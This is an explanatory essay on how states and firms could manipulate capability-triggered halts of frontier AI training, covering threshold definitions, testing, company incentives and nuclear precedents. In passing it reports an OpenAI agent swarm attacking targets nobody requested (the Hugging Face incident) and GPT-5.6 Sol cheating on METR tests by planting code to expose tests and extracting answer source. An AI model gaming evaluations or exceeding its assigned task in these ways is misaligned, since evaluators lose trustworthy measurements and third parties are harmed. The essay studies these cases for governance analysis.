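# How states and firms could manipulate decisions to halt AI training, and what could prevent it

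## What is a capability-triggered halt, and where can politics enter the decision?

A capability-triggered halt is an agreement to stop some or all training of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) once tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability. The ability could be breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help, or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The ability the parties choose is called the capability trigger. The threshold is the measured level at which the trigger counts as met, and the finding is the formal conclusion about whether a model has crossed it. The assessor is the body that tests the models and reports the result.

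No such agreement between states was in force by late November 2026. Claims about how states and firms would manipulate one therefore rest on how companies and governments test and govern AI now, the record of other international regimes, and formal models.

The idea grew out of "if-then commitments", which a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment explains. A developer or regulator commits in advance that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and that work will wait if they aren't ready. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about how soon models will become dangerous can accept the same commitment. Those who expect dangerous models soon get protection soon, while those who think the danger is remote expect to do little more than some testing. A halt is the severe version, which requires training to stop, possibly for rivals as well as for the developer whose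 model triggered it.

A fixed compute limit, by contrast, restricts training runs above a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), whatever the resulting model can do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that include an outright ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Everyone knows such a limit beforehand, and checking compliance is largely a matter of counting chips and hours. The great advantage of a capability trigger is that it allows large models that turn out to be harmless. But nobody knows in advance when the trigger will be met or by whose model, and somebody has to judge whether it has been.

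### Two proposals

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an early design, "coordinated pausing", in 2023, for companies rather than states. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model shows one, its developer pauses certain research and development and notifies the other developers, who pause related work. They study the capability, put precautions in place and resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions. Alaga and Schuett described several versions, including a voluntary scheme backed by public pressure, an agreement among developers with or without a shared auditor, and a legal duty. In all of them, a test result at one firm can stop work at its competitors.

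The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues propose, applies the same idea to states. Its parties would have to include the United States and China. The treaty would use training compute only as a first filter, covering models above a set FLOP threshold because more compute tends to bring more capability. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have created to test advanced models, would set and revise this threshold. They or other public bodies would then test the models at intervals during development, with some access to the models' inner workings as well as their answers. They could also demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level. If the institutes concluded that a model posed an unacceptable risk from loss of human control, another malfunction or malicious use, the states would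 have to ensure that its development paused.

As written, this provision pauses only the model in question, whereas coordinated pausing also stops other developers. Negotiators would therefore have to settle whether a finding about one country's model binds another country. Scholefield and colleagues describe the network of institutes as having authority to pause development, but their list of provisions gives states the ultimate responsibility for enforcing a pause, so enforcement would depend on a government that might dislike the finding.

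A national testing institute may get deep access and security clearance only for models built in its own jurisdiction, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work.

### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have adopted neither design. The scientific panel on AI that UN members committed to in 2024 offers advice and has no power to stop anyone. The United States and China have reached only modest agreements with each other.

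After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and a direct channel for reporting incidents. The official statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match, except that Beijing kept the word AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would owe the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Even a hotline,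 which doesn't require anyone to pause training, therefore needs a defined threshold.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident mechanism was still not operational in mid-November, and the two sides communicated mostly through direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters.

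Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that the two would establish "joint guardrails". He gave no content, timetable or method, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). VOA reported that Bessent added that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, but that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding.

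None of this commits anyone to slow down. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thinks the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

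### Five steps from ability to halt

A working halt would need much more than a channel. The decision to halt has five steps, and each could be manipulated in a different way.

1. Define the threshold. The parties agree which ability matters, which tests reveal it and what score is enough. A state can hold out for tests that its rival's models will pass sooner than its own.
2. Declare the models. Each party reports to the assessor the models and training runs it has. A state or firm can leave its strongest model off the list.
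3. Test them. The assessor tries to bring out each model's full ability through prompts, tools, time and further training, an effort known as elicitation. A developer can allow so little access or time that the tests miss what the model can do.
4. Make a finding. The assessor weighs the results and says whether the model has crossed the threshold. A government can lean on the assessor's members, or drag out their deliberations, until the answer suits it.
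5. Apply the consequence. The parties stop training, within whatever scope the agreement lays down. A government can accept the finding and then dispute what the halt covers and when it starts.

Because the steps run in sequence, a party that wants to prevent a halt only has to block one of them. A model won't be tested if nobody declares it, and even a sound finding has no effect if states refuse to act on it. Forcing an unwarranted halt is harder, at least under rules that require explicit approval of both the finding and the consequence. It becomes much easier if the rules make a halt the default, or if the threshold is so low that ordinary models cross it.

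### Politicization, honest disagreement and political choice

Politicization means letting a party's interests, rather than the agreed evidence, decide a finding. Many disputes over findings would not be politicized in this sense.

Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes of prompt can shift scores a great deal, so two competent teams can get different results from the same model. The UK's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Researchers also reasonably disagree about what a result means. Luca Righetti, one of the researchers Scholefield and colleagues discuss, holds that a model that cannot do a test task is probably safe in that respect, but that a model that can do it is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is very different from helping a layperson build a weapon. He would like tests that leave little room for doubt,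 such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts with AI help could build one. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil instead want developers to supply positive evidence of safety. Given identical data, an assessor who agrees with Righetti will report fewer crossings than one who agrees with Miotti and Wasil, and both may be acting in good faith.

Deciding how much risk to accept is properly a political matter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is for damage to a reactor's core to happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate how often cores will fail, but engineering alone can't establish that once in 10,000 years is rare enough. Someone answerable to the public has to choose that number, and also what chance of an AI catastrophe is acceptable.

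The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is weak on this point because its term "unacceptable risk" combines an estimate of the risk with a choice about how much risk to accept, and it leaves both to technical institutes. A government that dislikes the estimate can present its objection as a different view of what is acceptable, and an institute can pass off its own preference about risk as a measurement. Setting the acceptable level of risk before any results come in would at least make later changes to it visible.

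In principle, an assessment is politicized if the assessor would have reached the opposite conclusion from the same test records had the model belonged to the other country. This is hard to establish in practice because outsiders see the assessor's arguments but not its motives. A state that wants to delay a halt also doesn't need to say anything false. Evaluation is a young science with many real doubts, and the state can press them when its own model is being examined but not when another country's is.

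### False alarms and missed crossings

Assessors will also make honest mistakes. They can report that a model has crossed the threshold when it lacks the ability in question (a false alarm), or that it does not have the ability when it does (a missed crossing).

The Carnegie Endowment primer gives a typical cause of each kind of error. A model may look capable because it memorized similar tasks from its training data, and will fail at anything new. Or it may look harmless because the testers used the wrong prompts, gave it too few tools or did not train it further on the task. Experienced testers with time and resources can reduce the second kind of error, but they can never fully show that a better effort would have found nothing.

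Both arise because nobody can run the ideal test. For biological weapons, that would mean giving determined amateurs an AI adviser and seeing whether they manage to produce and release one. Testers instead use stand-ins, such as laboratory work on a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties, or sets of questions, which cost far less. Most of these are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy version very likely lacks the dangerous ability, but passing is only weak evidence that a model has it. Developers can also add a buffer by acting when tests suggest the ability is near, before it is plainly there.

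Easy tests and buffers both produce more false alarms but fewer missed crossings. That tradeoff is sensible if missing a dangerous model is much worse than stopping early. But it makes a halt easier to contest politically, because the halt would often begin on a finding that the danger is close, and the party that loses most could truthfully reply that no one had shown the model to be dangerous. Deliberate obstruction that hides a crossing can also pass for honest error, because poor prompting can produce the same low score.

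### State A and State B

A hypothetical shows how many months of progress such errors can equal. Suppose State A's best models are six months ahead of State B's, and the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, doubles every four months. Six months is one and a half doublings, so at any moment State A's models can handle tasks 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as long as State B's can.

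Suppose the threshold is a 32-hour task. State A's best model can now manage 16-hour tasks, and State B's can manage tasks of about 5.7 hours. State A reaches the threshold in four months, when State B is at 11.3 hours. If nothing stops State B, it reaches the threshold six months after State A.

The four-month figure comes from two reports. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for one of the data series kept by METR, a nonprofit that measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, gave roughly four months. The rate is disputed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 89 days for the period since 2024 but 196 days for the whole series since 2019, and a correction in March cut recent models' values by up to a fifth.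 A six-month lead means tasks about 4.1 times as long at the faster rate and about 1.9 times as long at the slower one. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the hypothetical assumes better tests than METR has.

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a test that brings out only half of a model's capability delays the finding by four months. State A's model would reach 32-hour tasks in month four but score only 16 hours. The assessor would report the crossing in month eight, when State A would have a model capable of 64-hour tasks, twice the agreed halt threshold.

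## Who gains from an early halt, and who from a late one?

Whether a four-month delay in the finding helps State A depends on what the halt then requires of State B. Under a freeze in place, every party stops at its present level, so the leader stays ahead. Followers can catch up under a common ceiling, which lets every party advance up to the threshold. The calculations below extend this hypothetical. They are an original illustration and are not based on any published study.

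Suppose the assessor detects State A's crossing at once, in month four, when State A is at 32-hour tasks and State B is at 11.3-hour tasks. A freeze holds both at those levels, so State A's task length stays 2.8 times State B's for as long as the freeze lasts. Under a ceiling, State A has to stop but State B can continue, reaching 16 hours in month six, 22.6 in month eight and 32 in month ten, when it catches up with State A.

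If weak testing delays the finding until month eight, State A has its 64-hour model by then, and a freeze again preserves an advantage of 2.8. Under a ceiling, State B can advance only to 32 hours, while State A keeps its 64-hour model unless the agreement requires State A to give it up.

| Design | Halt begins | State A six months later | State B six months later | State A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
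| Freeze in place | Month 4 | 32 hours | 11.3 hours | 2.8 times |
| Freeze in place | Month 8 | 64 hours | 22.6 hours | 2.8 times |
| Common ceiling | Month 4 | 32 hours | 32 hours | None |
| Common ceiling | Month 8 | 64 hours | 32 hours | 2 times |

Under a ceiling, then, State A has a strong reason to delay the finding and State B has a strong reason to hurry it. Under a freeze, delay changes the ratio between them only if they progress at different rates. If State A expects its lead to shrink from six months to three over the next year, a freeze today preserves a ratio of 2.8 and a freeze in a year preserves only 1.7, so State A will want the halt early and State B will want it late. If State A instead expects its lead to grow to nine months, waiting would lock in a ratio of 4.8, and State B should want to freeze now.

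Experts disagree about whether the gap between American and Chinese AI is widening or narrowing. Qi's (2026) *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a Global Times report, cites a Stanford index that puts the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percent. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a finding by the research group Epoch that Chinese public releases lag American ones by about seven months on average. The article would add two months, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that heads of top Chinese laboratories complain of a shortage of computing power, and that some doubt they will ever catch up. If these lab heads are right, Beijing would gain more from an early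 freeze than a late one, and still more from a ceiling.

### How long the halt lasts, who stays outside, and how frightened the parties are

Under a ceiling with a prompt finding, State A loses a month of its lead for every month the halt lasts, and has no lead left after six. A three-month halt would leave it three months ahead, so it might accept a ceiling for a short, fixed term but refuse an open-ended one. Under a freeze, State A keeps its full relative lead however long the halt lasts, so State B is the one likely to insist on an end date or compensation.

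All this assumes that State B keeps up its speed after State A stops, which ChinaTalk doubts. A follower saves money and effort by adopting methods the leader has already proven, buying training data months later at a lower price, and learning from the leader's models (in part, American companies allege, by illicit copying). The article estimates that without these advantages China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven, though it acknowledges that the evidence is scarce. If State B slowed to half its old speed with nobody to follow, it would need a year to reach the ceiling. State A would then lose less from each month of a halt and have less to gain from delaying the finding.

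Countries that don't join the agreement affect when State A and State B want the halt to end. Suppose State C is nine months behind State A and stays outside the agreement. It reaches 32-hour tasks in month 13 and, since nothing binds it, 64-hour tasks in month 17. State A and State B would both want the halt to end before month 13 unless they could hold State C back. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a research group that has drafted an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence, accepts that if only the leading country stops, the country in second place will catch up and carry on. It proposes bringing in both the United States and China, then denying advanced chips to everyone outside the agreement. This is at least conceivable because American companies design most of these chips, one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of them, and a single Dutch company supplies the most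 advanced machines for making them. The group also expects companies that bear the costs of compliance to lobby against joining if foreign competitors can undercut them.

Fear of catastrophe can outweigh all of these considerations. Let V be the value State A puts on its lead, K the loss it would suffer in a catastrophe, and p the chance that going past the threshold causes one. State A should be willing to give up its lead if pK is greater than V. If the catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as losing the lead, a chance of more than 5 percent is enough. But a government that thinks losing its lead would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe will keep going at risks its neighbours would find unacceptable.

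The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarizes a formal model with similar variables by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The variables are the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on their values, both sides pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to fear catastrophe more, but not when its chips are cut off. The model describes an idealized race between two players, but it suggests that convincing the laggard of the danger may matter more than restricting the laggard.

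A leader may ask for an early halt out of fear or to protect a shrinking lead, and the request looks the same in either case.

### Companies

Economists have a standard account of why a company might welcome a rule that hurts it. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a dominant firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it burdens competitors enough. The competitors cut output or charge more, and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if its price rises by more than its average cost. Suppose it sells a product for $10 that costs $8 to make. A new rule adds $1 to its costs and $3 to its rivals', and the price settles at $12. Its margin grows from $2 to $3. Unlike a price war, this doesn't require a period of losses or force anyone out of business.

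Salop and Scheffman's reasoning also applies to a halt in AI training, though they weren't writing about AI. A freeze pauses the leading developer's spending on its next model and stops competitors from training one that would displace its current model. The leader gives up growth but still has the best product on the market. A ceiling is much worse for the leader, because competitors would reach the same level within months and start cutting prices. Followers therefore prefer a ceiling to a freeze, and a follower close to overtaking the leader would resist a freeze the most.

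Open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and run, have the most to gain from a ceiling. Qi quotes an analysis by JPMorgan that two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, came close to the American frontier but were free to download and much cheaper to run. If the leaders had to stop, such developers could soon give away models equivalent to those the leaders sell. A freeze would keep them slightly behind the leaders, though nobody could recall the models they had already released.

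Chip sellers lose under both designs. A freeze immediately ends all demand for chips for frontier training, while a ceiling keeps the followers buying for some months. Sellers would still have customers who need chips to run finished models, but they would prefer a halt that comes late and covers little.

Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing would be a freeze among companies, since one developer's failed test would stop work at the others. *Coordinated Pausing* identifies antitrust law as a serious obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back their products look much like a cartel, whatever their reasons.

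### The dispute over "pacing the frontier"

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down for two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then having companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and finally seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. He said that pacing doesn't mean halting training. He argued that an extra year or two would let safety research catch up "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

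The same essay asked for tighter controls on China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei wanted Washington to refuse to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He wrote that the measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). He thought democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Anthropic had already argued months earlier that export controls were working and that the United States should act to stay ahead.

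Here the leader slows itself and tries to slow the follower more, which differs from both the freeze and the ceiling in the example. Suppose State A halves its pace, so that task length doubles every eight months, while controls stretch State B's doubling time to twelve. After a year, State A's advantage has grown from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 4. If the controls fail and State B keeps doubling every four months, it catches up by the end of the year. Chinese critics assume the controls would work, while American opponents of a slowdown assume they wouldn't.

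China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, quoted in Qi's article, says that a company which finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and that no company will actually do so. Ma's claim about motive matches the freeze calculation for a leader whose advantage is shrinking. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Some American critics also see a commercial motive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive asked for restraint, and he questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

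Chinese officials were suspicious of American proposals for limits before the essay appeared. The Los Angeles Times, citing four people who attended, reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024 the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thought they sincerely found extreme risks abstract and remote from the way China uses AI. Later that year the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, a limit that didn't require either to give up ground in the AI race.

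Washington, for its part, suspects that Beijing exaggerates how far behind it is. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which China pleads weakness and wins a compensating advantage and other concessions, and American officials now think this happened when China joined the World Trade Organization. In AI talks, a lagging country that asks for such an advantage is asking for something close to the same ceiling for both sides.

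Many American politicians reject any stop. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China, according to a Reuters report that Qi cites. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". In the formal model described above, a belief like that corresponds to the largest possible advantage for the winner, which leaves the least room for agreement.

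Johnson's claim is a much stronger argument against an open-ended halt by the United States alone than against a slowdown. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' computing power or research methods would take away a chunk of their lead, but probably not all of it. Waiting longer to release finished models might even preserve the true gap, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. These are one analyst's untested estimates.

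In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei answers the charge of self-interest by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of caution. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he also announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is some evidence of sincerity, since competitors can use the time to catch up. But only Anthropic knows how much the delay set it back, and six weeks is a modest part of a lead measured in months.

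The November essay also comes closer to a capability trigger. Amodei proposes that a qualified public agency set capability thresholds, though he doesn't give numbers for them, and that the law block companies from training or deploying models above those thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The rules would apply only to frontier companies, which counts against the idea that he designed them to burden small newcomers. Among the large companies, though, the rules would favour those with the strongest safety teams, and Anthropic would expect to be one of them.

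He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that this leaves open whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party, including China. His answer would be more informative than another statement of concern, because self-interest can explain why a leader wants its rivals held back, but less easily why it would accept a shared limit that let them catch up.

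None of this shows that the warning is false. METR, which is not a developer, investigated the Hugging Face incident, and who profits from the story doesn't change what the agents did. Amodei also acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents happened at Anthropic. But his forecast that such a swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months rests on his own judgement, so readers have good reason to discount it until someone without a stake has checked it. Not everyone who is alarmed would gain from a freeze. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is too weak, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

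A country that is behind in AI benefits from calling every limit on training an attempt at containment, because it can use the time without limits to catch up. China's suspicion that limits are meant to contain it may still be correct, and an essay that openly expresses hope of widening the American lead supports it.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

Nuclear history offers two tests of the pattern. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the US plan for atomic energy to a United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and inspect for violations, and no state could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the control system was working.

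Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban the weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls afterwards. Moscow objected that Baruch's sequence would require it to open its territory and give up its own programme while the Americans still had their bombs, and that the Americans would keep their knowledge in any event. Washington would not disarm before it could check on other countries. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out. Soviet scientists had started their first reactor on 25 December, and they tested a bomb in August 1949.

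As the example predicts, the follower, the Soviet Union, resisted an arrangement that began with a freeze, kept its programme running during the long talks, and caught up. But being behind may not explain its resistance, because Stalin's government would probably have refused foreign inspectors and the loss of its veto even if it had been ahead. The Baruch Plan also offered more than a freeze, since the United States would eventually have given up its arsenal.

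The comparison with AI also fails in two other ways. After Hiroshima nobody doubted that the bomb worked, whereas a capability-triggered halt would depend on a finding that either side could contest. And a bomb threatens mainly the people it is aimed at, while an AI system that escapes control could harm the country that built it. A follower in AI may therefore have a reason to stop that the Soviet Union lacked in 1946.

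### The test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958, only days after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. The United States was about to begin a series of 35 tests in the Pacific, so it could either cancel them or look like the obstacle to peace. It went ahead, and in August President Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October, when negotiations were due to open.

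All three powers then used the remaining time to test. Britain finished a series in September, and the United States tested until the day before the deadline. The Soviet Union resumed testing in the autumn and set off two more bombs in the first days of November. The moratorium then held for nearly three years. France, which was not a party, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet Union cited French testing when it announced in August 1961 that it would resume its own. The Soviet series that autumn included the largest nuclear explosion ever set off.

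In this case, the timing depended less on who was ahead than on where each state was in its own testing programme. A state that has just finished a series of nuclear tests can go without new ones for a while, and it gains if the halt interrupts a rival's series. Frontier training also comes in long, expensive runs, so a developer that has just finished one loses least by stopping and might claim at about that time that a halt is urgent. France was in the position of State C in the example, and its tests gave a party that wanted to leave the halt a respectable excuse.

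No finding triggered the 1958 moratorium, however. Governments chose the dates, so the episode shows them manipulating timing but is only weak evidence of how they would treat test results. Large explosions in the atmosphere also left fallout and shock waves that other countries could detect, so everyone knew that Moscow had finished its test series before it called for a stop. A training run leaves no comparable trace. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

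## How can the definition of the threshold favour one country's programme?

A state that wants its rival to stop first can argue over the definition of the threshold before anyone tests a model. A usable definition has to settle at least ten questions. Each has more than one defensible answer, and few of those answers affect every country's models equally.

The table below assumes that each side would rather see the other's model cross the threshold first. This holds if a halt binds only the party whose model crosses, or if a common ceiling lets the follower catch up. If a halt instead freezes both sides where they are, they would care more about how early the definition triggers it than about whose model does. The last column is inferred from how tests work, since no state has yet negotiated such a definition.

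| Question | Possible answer | Whom that answer could help |
|---|---|---|
| Which ability? | Hacking, but not weapons advice | A country whose models are weak at hacking |
| Which tasks? | Programming tasks written in English | A country whose models work best in another language |
| What pass mark? | A very high score | The leader, which gets more time |
| How reliable must success be? | Nine tries in ten | A country with capable but erratic models |
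| How much elicitation? | A few days and a small budget | A country whose models need the most coaxing |
| Which tools? | One plain interface for everybody | A developer whose models depend on its own software |
| What about cheating? | It counts as failure | A country whose models cheat the most |
| Do military models count? | No | The country with the strongest secret programme |
| Do internal models count? | Only after release | A country whose companies hold models back |
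| Do open-weight models count? | No | A country that publishes its best models |

The last three questions are about scope, and here the parties already know which answers would favour them. American companies often hold back their best models, while Chinese developers publish many of theirs, so counting only released models would understate American capabilities more than Chinese ones. Scholefield and colleagues would prefer their treaty to cover both civilian and military models. They also decline to exempt an international research institute, although several earlier proposals would let one such laboratory train models forbidden to everyone else. Such an exemption would give the parties a reason to compete over the laboratory's location and staffing.

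### Choosing and describing the ability

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six AI abilities that might justify costly precautions. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern hacking, and the others are persuasion and AI research. Karnofsky offers them as a starting point for discussion and wasn't writing about rivalry between states, but thresholds based on several of them would affect countries differently.

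One version of his AI research trigger is a model that can do all the work of a top company's main research teams at a similar total cost, counting salaries and computing. Suppose it costs $500,000 a year to have a model do one researcher's work. If a researcher costs $800,000 a year in one country and $300,000 in another, the model crosses the threshold at the first country's prices but not at the second's. Each government could give a respectable reason for using its own prices.

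For persuasion, Karnofsky suggests checking whether AI can change votes much more cheaply than television advertising or canvassing. This test requires competitive elections and researchers free to study them, so China would struggle to run it at home. One hacking trigger is a model that lets a moderately resourced state hack as well as the top intelligence services. Countries that already have such services would give up less by accepting this trigger than countries hoping to catch up.

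Loose wording leaves even more room for a government to choose a favourable reading. Karnofsky quotes company policies that refer to "meaningfully improved assistance" to a would-be weapon maker, or to "significantly enabling" a non-expert. The ambiguity does little harm while models are weak, but it starts to matter as they approach the threshold, when a government also has most to gain from its preferred reading.

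### Whether cheating counts

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a software task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it (METR, 2026). It used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In some tasks, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the tests it would later face. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

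METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours but left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

Sol is well below the earlier hypothetical's 32-hour threshold under the usual scoring rule and above it under either alternative, although the records of what the model did are identical. The choice of rule also changes how models rank. Transformer notes that a horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would put Sol far ahead. If Sol and Mythos came from rival countries, the scoring rule could determine which country had to stop.

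The definition should specify how much uncertainty the parties will accept as well as the scoring rule, because the estimates are so uncertain. Under METR's usual rule, the estimate of 11.3 hours has a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40, so a cautious treaty that required action whenever the top of the interval passed 32 hours would halt Sol. The estimate of 71 hours has an interval of 13 to 11,400, so a treaty that required the bottom of the interval to pass 32 hours would let Sol continue even under the rule that produces the higher estimate.

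How cheating should be scored depends on what the threshold is for. If the worry is that a model could replace software engineers, cheating should count as failure because the model hasn't done the task. If the worry is hacking or escape from human control, a model that breaks into its own test has shown some of the skill in question, and scoring that as failure looks perverse. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so whoever writes the instructions has some influence over the result.

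METR didn't regard any of its three numbers as a robust measurement. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the general trend in AI progress to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. An assessor bound to a numerical threshold would have had to pick one of the numbers. It could do what METR did if it were allowed to use judgement, but a government would then have more reason to pressure it.

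### Which software the model uses

A harness is the software through which a model takes a test. It gives the model each task, submits the model's answers and determines what the model can remember between steps. The harness can make a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Success at puzzle games would not be a reason to halt training, but memory is likely to matter for any long task, including a dangerous one.

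ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

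ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, from none to maximum. Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and between 96.7 and 99.9 percent with the adapter. If the threshold were 80 percent, the choice of harness would determine whether Astra had crossed it, at every level of effort.

A spending limit could determine the choice of harness even if the rules didn't specify one. All six adapter runs cost less than $25,000 and all six Standard runs cost more, so a cap at that figure would have cut short only the Standard runs. This is the opposite of the usual effect, since a tight budget normally makes a model look weaker.

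ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison between companies, and says the adapter measures how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. The adapter seems the better test for deciding on a halt, because someone who wanted to misuse the model would give it the best software available. But the developer knows most about which software that is, and would have a strong incentive to supply something mediocre if it faced a halt.

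### What companies already argue for

In July 2026, five weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for different test settings. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI recommended that anyone comparing models use the settings in its own products.

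ARC Prize then reported Astra's results with both harnesses and said it would continue to do so. The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI's argument had some effect. The argument was also a good one, since a player that forgets its reasoning after each move is at an obvious disadvantage. But OpenAI was asking for settings that raised its score when a high score was good publicity. If a high score stopped training, the company would have reason to defend the old harness, and it could use ARC Prize's argument about fair comparison.

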